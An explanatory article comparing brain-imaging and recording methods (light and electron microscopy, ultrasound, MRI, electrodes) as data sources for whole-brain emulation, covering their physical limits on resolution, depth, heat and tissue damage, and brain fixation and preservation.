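# How brain-imaging methods compare as sources of data for whole-brain emulation

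## What an emulation needs to know about a brain

Whole-brain emulation, informally called uploading, is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has emulated a mouse or human brain, but researchers have built basic models of nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported that scientists expect a full emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades.

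A model of a particular brain needs data on how that brain is wired and how it behaves. The instruments that might supply this data range from electron microscopes to electrodes on the scalp, and they differ widely in what they can detect and how they affect the brain.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the steps by which its processor changes them, and ignores the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, carried the idea over to brains and gave it a formal definition. Take a system with a state x(t), a rule f that updates the state in response to inputs I, and a function g that turns the state into outputs O:

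x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own update rule F, simulates this one if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken strictly, the definition probably excludes every brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave as the original might have.

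*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. More diaries would improve the imitation but would not supply the missing information, so an emulation needs measurements from inside the head.

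How much of the brain counts as "whole" is a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the neurons.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell with a body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and usually one long thin fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. An axon passes its signal on at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the axon releases transmitter molecules, which cross a cleft of roughly 20 to 30 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and bind to receptors on the next neuron. This makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Some neurons also pass current directly to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions.

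Firing means sending a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long, down the axon. In the 1920s the physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded spikes from single nerve fibres and found that a stronger stimulus makes the spikes more frequent. Neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at rest, while some sensory neurons in the fruit fly exceed 200. Most neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, however, seem to signal with graded changes of voltage, and only a few fire spikes.

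The thinnest axons are about 50 nm across or less, around a tenth of the wavelength of green light, and the gaps between neighbouring cells average only about 20 nm. Following one of these axons takes a three-dimensional image with very small voxels, the blocks of volume that are each represented by a single value. Participants in the 2007 workshop settled on voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm. Researchers now usually put synaptic resolution, which is fine enough to trace the thinnest axons and find individual synapses, at 10 to 20 nm per voxel. The corresponding target for time resolution is a millisecond, the duration of a spike, although the brain also changes physically over decades, about twelve orders of magnitude more slowly.

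The neuron counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Voxels at 10 nm on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 2 × 10¹² |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |
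| Human | 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ | about 1.2 × 10²¹ |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's but 30 million times the volume, because large brains pack their neurons more loosely. A microscope has to image the whole volume, including the wiring between cell bodies, so the amount of imaging grows much more from fly to human than the number of neurons does.

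### What structural and functional data fix in a model

Structural data describe the shapes, connections and molecules of a brain's cells. The best-known example is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Functional data describe activity over time, such as which neurons fired and when.

A simple and widely used model of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, makes the division of labour visible. In one common form, the voltage V of neuron i obeys

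τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

where Eᵢ is the neuron's resting voltage, τᵢ sets how quickly it returns to rest, sⱼ(t) is the input arriving from neuron j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. When Vᵢ crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

A connectome shows which of the connection weights wᵢⱼ are zero. In a large brain nearly all of them are, so this is a lot of information. The number and size of the synapses between two neurons also give a rough idea of how strong their connection is. But a wiring map alone doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how excitable each neuron is, or how fast it recovers. Molecular annotation, which labels the map with the transmitters and proteins present at each place, narrows these down. The transmitter usually indicates the sign of a connection, while receptors and ion channels (the pores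 that let charge through a cell's membrane) affect its strength and the neuron's excitability.

Functional recordings also constrain the same unknowns. Modellers adjust the free parameters until the model's firing rates and spike timing match those of the animal. They can also hold back some recordings to test how well the model works.

Even long recordings of a brain's activity may not be enough to identify the right parameters, because different circuits can produce identical activity. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that experimenters will also have to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and measure how the others respond. They list inferring activity from wiring alone as an unsolved problem. Datasets that include both structure and function from the same individual would help most with this problem, but they are exceptionally rare.

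### The 2008 roadmap's requirements

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, how much detail an emulation needs depends on scale separation, the condition in which large-scale events do not depend on the particulars of events at a much smaller scale. Computers have scale separation, so one can predict what a program will do without tracking the currents in each transistor. If brains have it at the level of neurons and synapses, a model can leave out individual molecules. If they have it nowhere above the level of atoms, emulation is probably hopeless in practice.

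The roadmap ranks eleven possible levels of detail, from broad functional modules at level 1 down to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would require a level between 4 and 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses, level 5 adds ion channels and voltages within each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and metabolic chemicals. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

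This disagreement strongly affects the choice of instrument. According to the roadmap, microscopes already had the resolution needed for emulation down to level 5 by 2008, and the remaining work was to handle tissue and data on a vast scale. Below that level, sharper images add little, and emulation requires methods that can map proteins and other molecules across a whole brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom favoured destructive scanning for the first emulations, which means fixing or freezing the brain, cutting it into thin slices and imaging them. (Fixation is chemical treatment that locks tissue in place and ends all living activity.) Their reasons were mostly practical. Dead tissue tolerates stains, radiation and knives that living tissue does not, so engineers can use a wider range of physical effects to scan it. Slicing also brings every part of the brain to a surface. Destructive scanning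 had already worked on a small scale, most famously in the worm wiring diagram that John White and colleagues published in 1986 from electron micrographs of serial sections. No one had scanned a living brain in similar detail, and the main proposal for doing so relied on medical nanorobots that did not exist.

The scan would lose the brain's activity at that moment. Working memory may exist only as a continuing pattern of firing, and that pattern would vanish, along with the momentary levels of calcium and diffusing chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to cause amnesia for the period just before the scan, but not the loss of the person, because coma patients can wake up and people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

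Those cases are good evidence that a brain can restart without its ongoing activity, but weaker evidence that a scan would capture what restarting requires. The patients' brains still had their receptors and ion channels in place, and an electron micrograph shows very little about them.

The roadmap also gives informal estimates of which complications an emulation would have to include:

| Likelihood of being necessary | Feature |
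|---|---|
| Very likely | Synaptic adaptation; transmitters and neuromodulators still unknown in 2008; ion channels still unknown in 2008 |
| Likely | The spinal cord |
| Somewhat likely | Signalling by molecules that diffuse between cells; the body's chemical environment; new neurons and the remodelling of branches |
| Possible | Glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells); direct electrical effects between neighbouring neurons |
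| Very unlikely | Ongoing activity at the time of the scan; quantum computation; analogue computation; true randomness |

Synaptic adaptation is a temporary weakening or strengthening of a synapse after repeated use. Simulating it takes little computation, since it adds only one to three variables per synapse. However, researchers still have to find the values of those variables, and a static image does not show a synapse changing.

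Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often over wide areas and for longer than a single synaptic signal lasts. About 200 were known in 2008. The roadmap's table lists the undiscovered ones as a minor problem to implement, on the grounds that they would resemble the known ones, but its text describes quantitative models of these interactions as "a sizeable challenge". Later evidence fits the text better than the table. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small protein fragments that act as signals), while chemists had identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. Most brain models still leave neuromodulation out.

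The table's most important judgement is that an emulation is "very unlikely" to need the brain's ongoing activity, because most of the scanning methods the roadmap covers fail if this is wrong. The judgement applies only to the brain's momentary state. Even if an emulation doesn't need the firing pattern from one particular second, it could still need recordings of how the neurons generally behave. The roadmap aims to deduce this behaviour from the scan itself and lists a demonstration of this as a milestone. Zanichelli and colleagues would rather record a small animal's brain while the animal is alive, then slice and map the same brain. For mice and humans, in which nobody can record every neuron, they also rely on deduction, using rules learned in the smaller animals.

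### Terms of comparison

Spatial resolution is the smallest separation at which a method can distinguish two objects, and temporal resolution is the shortest interval at which it can distinguish two events. A wiring map needs a spatial resolution of 10 to 20 nm, but the imaging can be slow because fixed tissue doesn't move. A recording of activity has to be fast enough to keep pace with spikes, but its spatial resolution can be a few hundred times coarser because it only has to distinguish one cell from the next. Even the small cell bodies of the fly's central brain are mostly 2 to 6 micrometres across.

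Depth is how far below the surface a method still works. The brain of a larval zebrafish is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, whereas the middle of a human brain is about 45 millimetres from the outside. Coverage is the share of the brain that a method captures. The human cerebellum, at the back of the head, takes up a tenth of the brain's volume but contains about 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons. A method that records the entire cerebral cortex and nothing else would miss more than four-fifths of the neurons.

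Fixed tissue can show a brain's structure but not its activity, so recording activity requires living tissue. But living tissue moves, is damaged by strong light or radiation, and can be imaged only for a limited time.

Finally, invasiveness is what a method does to the subject, and it has four grades. Non-invasive methods measure from outside an intact head. Surgical methods open the skull or place a device inside it. Surgical methods with added genes also modify neurons to make a sensor protein, typically one that brightens when the cell is active, though transparent zebrafish larvae need only the genes. Destructive methods use up the tissue.

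For human brains, the grades roughly correspond to legal and ethical limits. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that optical recording of single neurons is not currently viable in people, partly because it requires genetic modification. Living people can therefore be studied only with non-invasive and surgical methods, while destructive methods are limited to brains after death or small pieces that surgeons remove during treatment.

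## Physical limits on resolution, depth and speed

Engineering and physics both limit how finely, how deep and how fast anyone can record a living brain. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) tried to work out the physical limits. They asked what it would take to record every spike in a mouse brain at once, assuming 75 million neurons.

"Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording" considered what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain. It called for 1,000 measurements of each neuron per second, because the timing of spikes to within a millisecond can affect how a network behaves. Even at one bit per measurement, the brain's roughly 75 million neurons would produce 7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. To keep the brain working normally, the paper allowed the equipment to warm the tissue by at most 2 °C and displace at most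 1% of its volume. It concluded that every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude in some key respect. It described its figures as first approximations and predicted that readers would learn as much from where the reasoning failed as from where it held.

### Light

A lens can't focus light to a point. Light is a wave and spreads as it passes through the lens's opening, an effect called diffraction, so a single glowing molecule appears as a blurred spot. Abbe's formulas, which *Advances in high-resolution imaging of centrioles and cilia* sets out, give the smallest separation at which a microscope can distinguish two such spots:

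sideways: d = λ / 2NA,  in depth: d = 2λ / NA²

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Blue-green light of 500 nm and an NA of 1.35 give a resolution of 185 nm sideways and about 550 nm in depth. *Super-Resolution Molecular and Functional Imaging of Nanoscale Architectures* gives a typical spot size in practice of 200 to 300 nm across, which is a little worse, and about 550 nm deep.

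Diffraction in an ordinary light microscope blurs a point into a spot 250 nm across, five times as wide as the thinnest axons, so the microscope can't follow a brain's wiring. Recording activity takes far less detail, so the diffraction limit hardly matters there. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a lens about a millimetre wide, placed 10 mm away, could distinguish neurons 10 micrometres (µm) apart.

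The real obstacle in living tissue is scattering. Membranes and other small structures deflect photons, and the share that travels straight falls exponentially with depth z:

I(z) = I₀ e^(−z/ℓ)

The scattering length ℓ is about 25 to 200 µm for visible and near-infrared light. Even when ℓ is 200 µm, only 0.7% of the photons get 1 mm into the brain without being deflected. At 5 mm, roughly the middle of a mouse brain, the share is about one in 70 billion. At 45 mm, the middle of a human brain, it is about one in 10⁹⁸, and no laser could make up for that. Many of the scattered photons leave the head again, which makes near-infrared spectroscopy possible, but their direction no longer shows where they came from.

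Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less than visible light, and excite fluorescent molecules only at the focus of the beam. The detector can therefore collect light from any direction, because it all comes from the focus. Zanichelli and colleagues give working depths of 200 to 300 µm for ordinary one-photon microscopes, 600 to 800 µm for two-photon and 1 to 1.3 mm for three-photon ones. In 2013 Marblestone and colleagues had estimated a depth of 1 to 2 mm for the best infrared wavelengths, and that estimate has held up well. They also suggested ways to image deeper, such as implanting lenses or optical fibres close to the neurons, or measuring how the tissue scatters light and shaping the beam to cancel the effect. The second method is hard to use in a living animal because the scattering keeps changing, so the correction must change too.

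Scanning microscopes are also limited by speed because they visit one point at a time. The fastest systems of 2013 took 0.1 microseconds to move between points, so a single beam would have needed about ten seconds to visit every neuron in a mouse brain once. That is 10,000 times too slow to sample each neuron every millisecond. Faster scanners would still be limited by the time a fluorescent molecule takes to emit its light. At 0.1 to 1 nanoseconds per neuron, one beam could complete only about 10 to 100 rounds a second, so at least 10 to 100 beams would have to work in parallel.

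Fast recordings also run short of photons. A source that produces N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, so it takes 10,000 photons to measure brightness to within 1%. Brooks, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Optical constraints on two-photon voltage imaging*, express the photon rate that a detector needs from each neuron as

Γ = f × (SNR / β)²

where f is the number of measurements per second, β is the fractional change in brightness during the event, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise that the experimenter wants. Take a voltage indicator, a molecule whose brightness follows the voltage across the cell's membrane. If a spike changes its brightness by 10%, then 1,000 measurements a second with an SNR of 10 require 10 million photons a second from every neuron. A calcium indicator, a protein that brightens as calcium enters an active neuron, can change by 100% and stay bright for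 a tenth of a second or more. At 30 measurements a second it needs only 3,000 photons. The price is that the timing of individual spikes becomes blurred.

### Ultrasound

Sound can cross soft tissue that would scatter light completely. The finest detail it can show is about one wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency. At 1,540 metres per second and 15 megahertz (MHz) that is 0.1 mm. Higher frequencies give finer detail, but brain tissue also absorbs them more strongly:

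loss in decibels = 0.5 × frequency in MHz × distance in centimetres

Every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power. The table applies both formulas. Its last column is for an echo that travels 45 mm to the middle of a human brain and 45 mm back, ignoring the skull.

| Frequency | Wavelength | Power lost per cm of brain | Power lost by an echo from the middle of a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MHz | 0.5 mm | 1.4-fold | 22-fold |
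| 15 MHz | 0.1 mm | 5.6-fold | 6 million-fold |
| 25 MHz | 0.06 mm | 18-fold | 2 × 10¹¹-fold |
| 100 MHz | 0.015 mm | 100,000-fold | 10⁴⁵-fold |

Bone attenuates ultrasound about 44 times as strongly as brain tissue does. At 15 MHz, one millimetre of bone cuts the power about 2,000-fold, so high-resolution ultrasound imaging usually needs an opening or an artificial window in the skull.

Distinguishing single neurons would take ultrasound of roughly 60 to 100 MHz. An instrument that tolerates a loss of 80 decibels could detect a 100 MHz echo from about 8 mm down, deep enough to cover most of a mouse brain but only the outer part of a human one. Recording activity would also require something that reflects sound differently when a neuron fires, and Marblestone and colleagues expected this to require new indicators. Researchers have since engineered one, a gas-filled protein shell that responds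 to calcium, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues it takes 3.5 seconds to reach half its full signal. For now, the indicator's chemistry limits speed more than the acoustics do.

Ultrasound's short wavelength is also useful for getting data out of sensors implanted in the brain. Radio transmitters can't operate independently unless they are roughly a wavelength apart. At 10 GHz a radio wavelength is 3 cm, several times the width of a mouse brain, whereas 10 MHz ultrasound has a wavelength of only 0.15 mm. Marblestone and colleagues therefore ruled out radio for carrying a whole brain's activity and thought that ultrasound or infrared light might work.

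### Magnetic resonance imaging

An MRI scanner aligns hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, with a strong magnetic field. It then tips them with a radio pulse and records the signal they emit as they recover. But water molecules keep moving while the scanner measures them. In a time t, a molecule typically drifts along any one direction by

√(2Dt)

where D, the diffusion coefficient of water, is about 2,300 µm² per second. During a measurement of 100 milliseconds that is 21 µm. The distance in all three dimensions together is √(6Dt), or 37 µm, and Marblestone and colleagues take this as the approximate limit on resolution. A cube of mouse cortex 37 µm on each side contains about five neurons.

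Measuring for 10 milliseconds would reduce the distance to 12 µm. But a shorter measurement collects less signal, and the nuclei still need 100 to 1,000 milliseconds to recover before the next fully independent measurement.

Weak signal is often the more serious problem. The signal is proportional to the number of nuclei in a voxel, and so to the voxel's volume. If a voxel shrinks from 1 mm to 0.1 mm on each side, the signal falls to a thousandth of its original strength. Averaging n scans improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by √n, so it would take a million scans to make up the difference. In one experiment that Marblestone and colleagues describe, imaging fruit-fly embryos at 20 µm in a 2.5 × 2.5 × 5 mm block took 54 minutes, even with a contrast agent that speeds up the recovery of the nuclei.

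Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, has a resolution much coarser than the diffusion limit because it detects a haemodynamic signal, a change in blood flow or oxygen that follows neural activity by a second or more and spreads over about a millimetre. A contrast agent that responded directly to neural activity could remove this restriction, but the diffusion of water would still limit resolution.

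### Electrodes and the tissue they displace

An electrode inside the brain picks up spikes from the neurons around it. Right next to a cell, a spike reaches 0.1 to 1 millivolt (mV), and at a distance r it has faded to roughly

V(r) = V₀ e^(−r/r₀)

Experimenters have measured r₀ at about 28 µm in both salamander retina and cat cortex. A spike of 1 mV therefore shrinks to 0.17 mV at 50 µm and 0.03 mV at 100 µm. At 130 µm it is down to 0.01 mV, about the level of the background noise from the electrode and from other neurons. This gives the electrode's listening radius:

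r_max = r₀ ln(SNR) = 28 µm × ln(100) ≈ 130 µm

Better electronics would increase an electrode's listening radius only logarithmically. With a tenth of the noise, the radius would be only 190 µm.

With one recording site for every cube 150 µm on a side, a mouse brain would need about 130,000 sites. But each site would pick up around 800 neurons, and software would have to work out which of them produced each spike, a task called spike sorting. Marblestone and colleagues tested whether this was possible by treating the electrode as a communication channel. Shannon's theorem limits the information such a channel can carry to

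C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. For the 400 or so more distant neurons, the limit came to about 40 kilobits a second, whereas identifying every neuron's spikes to the millisecond takes 400. Perfect compression could cut the requirement to about 20, but that would leave little to spare, and real spikes have such similar shapes that they make a poor code. The team settled on about 100 neurons per site as the likely ceiling, with 10 as an optimistic figure for the software of the time.

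Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, revisited the problem with another decade of data and found that recent devices typically resolve no more than about three neurons per site. The table below applies each assumption to a whole mouse brain. The wire diameters are calculated from the 1% limit on displaced volume, assuming each site has its own wire with an average length of 4 mm.

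| Neurons resolved per site | Recording sites needed | Maximum wire diameter |
|---|---|---|
| All within 130 µm (about 800) | 130,000 | 3.2 µm |
| 100 | 750,000 | 1.3 µm |
| 10 | 7.5 million | 0.4 µm |
| 3 | 25 million | 0.2 µm |

Recent probes have also changed how researchers sort spikes. In many of the arrays that Marblestone and colleagues considered, the recording sites were too far apart for more than one to detect the same neuron. Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with densely packed sites, often detect a single neuron on more than a dozen sites, according to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*. Comparing the signals from these sites helps researchers locate the neuron and distinguish it from its neighbours, but it requires many sites per neuron.

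In 2013 the wires did not look like a fundamental obstacle, since manufacturers could already make conductors this thin. Kaszás and colleagues are more pessimistic because the wires have to be inserted into the brain. The force needed to buckle a thin rod is proportional to the fourth power of its radius. By the 2013 calculation, a tungsten rod 2 mm long and 10 µm thick buckles at about a thousandth of a newton, comparable to the force measured when inserting somewhat thicker electrodes. The same rod at 0.4 µm thick would buckle at about 1/400,000 of that force.

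Thicker probes can be inserted, but they kill cells. Kaszás and colleagues define a device's "butcher number" as the number of neurons it destroys during insertion divided by the number it records. Recording nearly all the neurons in a region without much disturbance would require a value below 0.05. The lowest value among the 28 studies they tabulate is about 1.5, so every one of these devices destroyed more neurons than it recorded. Three of the arrays used in people had values above 270. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review, cites a more optimistic theoretical analysis in which arrays of advanced probes might someday record most of the neurons in the cortex. The butcher numbers are rough estimates based on each device's geometry, but they describe existing devices, and the gap between the lowest value and 0.05 is too large to be a rounding error.

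Shrinking an electrode also raises its impedance, which adds thermal noise. *NEMO* (2026) points out that the amplifier also loses signal once the electrode's impedance approaches the amplifier's, typically around 10 megaohms. *Ultra-sensitive graphene-based electro-optic sensors for optically-multiplexed neural recording* (2026) notes that electrical wiring limits the number of channels. Both papers propose sensors that convert a neuron's voltage into a change in light, because one optical guide can carry many channels. This could reduce the number of wires, though the sensors would still have to be close to the neurons.

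### Heat

Any method that puts energy into a living brain warms it, and the blood carries the heat away. The steady power that warms a brain of mass m by ΔT is approximately

P = ρ c f m ΔT

where ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of blood and f is the blood flow per gram of brain. In a mouse, the blood removes about 0.038 watts per gram for each degree of warming. For half a gram of brain and the permitted 2 °C, the limit comes to 38 milliwatts (mW), which Marblestone and colleagues round to 40.

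Two-photon imaging of the whole brain would deliver about 10 watts, or 250 times the limit. A laser pulse carries about 0.1 nanojoules, and each of the 10⁸ neurons would need at least one pulse per measurement, with 1,000 measurements a second. Tiny wireless chips spread through the brain would use around 8 watts if they needed as much energy per bit as the radio-frequency identification tags of 2013.

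The 40 mW figure was probably too strict, as its authors suspected. Brooks and colleagues cite an experiment in which lasting damage appeared after continuous scanning of a square millimetre at 250 mW, and they use 200 mW as a reasonable ceiling. *Quantitative analysis of 1300-nm three-photon calcium imaging in the mouse brain* found no tissue response after 20 minutes at 100 mW, but did find a response in some mice at 150 mW. These lasers heated a small region under a glass window, which can cool the brain, so the results don't translate directly into a limit for the whole brain. Even if the limit were 200 mW, the 10-watt scheme would use 50 times that much power.

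Even if a laser doesn't damage the tissue, its heat could distort the activity being measured. A change of 1 °C can alter how often neurons fire, and *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* notes that various aspects of physiology respond to changes of less than 2 °C.

Heat and photon noise together prevent recordings from being both fast and large. Brooks and colleagues calculate that, more than 300 µm deep in mouse cortex, two-photon imaging with a good present-day voltage indicator and an ordinary pulsed laser can follow at most about 12 neurons at once, at their target of 1,000 measurements a second and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that light beads microscopy with calcium indicators might record up to a million neurons, but only about twice a second. That is a little over 1% of a mouse's neurons, at a 500th of the speed the 2013 analysis called for.

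### Why fixed tissue escapes most of these limits

The limits on heat, displaced tissue and speed apply only to living brains, although intense radiation can still damage a fixed sample. If a measurement requires 10,000 photons, a microscope can collect them from a fixed sample over a second instead of a millisecond, and a project can image the same brain for years.

Cutting the brain into thin slices removes the depth limit, because light no longer has to cross the rest of the brain. With a scattering length of 200 µm, 78% of the light passes through a 50 µm slice without scattering. There are two ways around the diffraction limit. One is to use an electron microscope, which can resolve far finer detail because electrons have wavelengths thousands of times shorter than those of visible light. The other is to embed the tissue in a gel and swell it. If the tissue becomes 16 times longer in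 every direction, a blur of 250 nm corresponds to about 16 nm of the original brain, but the volume to be imaged grows about 4,000-fold.

MRI benefits less. A scanner can average the signal from a preserved brain for many hours, but fixation doesn't stop the water from diffusing.

A proposed method called molecular recording would have some of these advantages for recording activity. Each neuron would contain an enzyme that copies a known strand of DNA and makes more mistakes when the cell is active. After the animal's death, researchers would sequence the copies and read the history of activity from the positions of the errors. This would need no wires or laser beams, and every neuron could record at the same time. But enzymes that start together soon fall out of step, which limits how precisely activity can be timed. Marblestone and colleagues report that even 10,000 copies per cell would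 not give a resolution better than 10 milliseconds for more than a few seconds, unless engineers could resynchronise the enzymes or build better ones than those found in nature. Nobody had demonstrated such a recorder in neurons when they wrote.

### What a physical limit can prove

A physical limit rules out a method only under stated conditions, which engineers can sometimes change. Abbe's formulas are still correct, yet light microscopes now regularly show details much smaller than 200 nm. *Modern RNA Quantification Methods* describes how some of them do this by switching fluorescent molecules on and off, so that neighbours don't glow at the same time and their blurred spots don't overlap. Each spot is still as wide as Abbe's formula requires.

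Several of the limits on living brains depend on conditions like these. The scattering length applies to untreated tissue, and some researchers are testing agents that make tissue more transparent. The thresholds of 2 °C, 1% and 1,000 measurements a second are choices. Marblestone and colleagues say that nobody had established how much displaced tissue a brain can tolerate, and that their 1% was a first guess. An emulation project that needed only 100 measurements a second would need a tenth as many laser pulses.

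Zanichelli and colleagues go too far when they describe recording every neuron in a human brain as "permanently out of reach", because the calculations don't cover methods that haven't been invented yet. The calculations are strong evidence that no known sensor could do it, and they show that unscattered light will never reach the middle of an intact, untreated human brain.

The absence of a physical limit does not make a method feasible. The wires needed to record from a whole mouse brain would fit within 1% of its volume, but there is still no way to insert them. The gap between what physics allows and what technology can do is even wider in computing. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Allowing some margin above that, Marblestone and colleagues calculate that chips could in principle process a minimal recording of a whole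 mouse brain on about 16 nanowatts. They estimate that 2013 technology would need 8 watts, 500 million times as much, and by then the steady fall in chips' operating voltage had already stalled.

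## Electron microscopy of fixed brain tissue

Every complete wiring map of a nervous system so far has come from electron microscopy. Its resolution is already good enough, so mapping the wiring of a mouse or human brain depends on the other steps, such as preserving a large brain evenly and tracing each cell through tens of thousands of slices.

### From a brain to a wiring map

A technician first pumps fixative through the blood vessels of a deeply anaesthetised laboratory animal. In this step, called perfusion, the capillaries carry the fixative to within a few tens of micrometres of nearly every cell. The usual fixatives, formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, are small molecules that link neighbouring proteins together.

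Fixed tissue consists of much the same light elements as the resin later used to embed it, so an electron beam would show almost no contrast between them. To create contrast, the technician soaks the tissue in heavy metals, especially osmium, which binds mainly to the fatty molecules in membranes and makes the outlines of cells appear dark. Alcohol or acetone then replaces the water in the tissue, and a liquid resin replaces the solvent and hardens into a block. AlphaGalileo's *Mapping the mind*, which describes a laboratory that studies zebrafish larvae, reports that fixing, staining and embedding take up to a week. A diamond knife then cuts the block into slices 25 nm thick, and losing a single slice can ruin months of work.

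The microscope photographs each slice in overlapping tiles. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software joins the tiles and stacks the slices, correcting for the stretching, folding and rotation that cutting introduces. The alignment has to be accurate to well under the width of an axon, because if a slice sits 50 nm out of place, a thin axon can line up with its neighbour.

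Segmentation software then divides the image into individual cells. One widely used kind, the flood-filling network, starts from a voxel inside a cell and repeatedly adds adjacent voxels that it classifies as part of the same cell, until it reaches membrane on every side. Other programs detect synapses, which appear as a dark thickening of the membrane next to a cluster of vesicles, the small sacs that hold transmitter. People then proofread the result.

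### What fixation keeps and loses

Fixation preserves membranes, synapses and vesicles, and it holds most proteins, including receptors and ion channels, roughly where they were. It ends the brain's activity and eliminates the differences in ion concentration across membranes, and many small dissolved molecules wash away.

Chemical fixation also distorts the tissue. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared perfused mouse cortex with pieces frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The frozen pieces kept the natural space between cells, which shrinks in perfused tissue. They also had a smaller volume of glia and more vesicles docked at the synapses, ready for release. These distortions probably matter little for a wiring map, but they would bias estimates of synapse strength based on docked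 vesicles. High-pressure freezing works only to a depth of about 0.2 mm, so it can't replace chemical fixation for whole brains.

Large brains are hard to fix and stain because the time a chemical takes to soak in from the surface grows with the square of the depth. If fixative takes an hour to reach 1 mm, it takes about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks, to reach 45 mm, and the middle of the brain decays in the meantime. The fluid-filled cavities inside a human brain shorten the distance somewhat. Perfusion through the blood vessels avoids this problem as long as the vessels are open.

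Technicians usually stain the tissue by soaking it in heavy-metal solutions. Mikula and Denk (2015), in *High-resolution whole-brain staining for electron microscopic circuit reconstruction*, stained an entire mouse brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report routinely robust results only for samples about 1 mm thick. A human brain would therefore have to be cut into about 150 slabs for staining. Larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slabs of this thickness, and every axon that crosses a cut has to be matched to its continuation in the next slab.

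### Preserving a whole human brain

The best-tested way to keep a large brain for later scanning is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which McIntyre and Fahy introduced in 2015. They perfused rabbit and pig brains with glutaraldehyde and then, over several hours, with rising concentrations of ethylene glycol. Once the concentration reached 65%, they cooled the brains to −135 °C. The ethylene glycol made the liquid turn to glass instead of ice, so no crystals tore the membranes. After rewarming, electron micrographs from many regions showed crisp synapses and axons that were easy to trace.

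The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the method its prizes for preserving a small mammal's brain in 2016 and a large mammal's in 2018. The judges looked at samples from across each brain, which is reasonable evidence that the tissue was evenly preserved, though nobody traced an axon from one end of a brain to the other. Because fixation comes first, the procedure offers no prospect of reviving the tissue.

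These animals were healthy, and the fixative reached them before decay began. Most people die under worse conditions. Once blood stops flowing, cells run out of energy within minutes and start to swell. The vessels deteriorate too. Adelbert Ames and colleagues showed in 1968 that after several minutes without circulation, parts of a rabbit's brain no longer fill when flow resumes. Fixative pumped in later would fail to reach the same areas.

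*Postmortem changes in brain cell structure* (Krassner, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 studies of how brain cells decay after death. Membranes begin to deform within minutes, but the arrangement and connections of cells seem to last longer. Membrane structure then disappears gradually, usually over several hours to several days, depending on temperature, species and how researchers examined the tissue. The slower loss of connections is encouraging, but software must infer the connections from the membranes, and one broken membrane can make two cells look like one.

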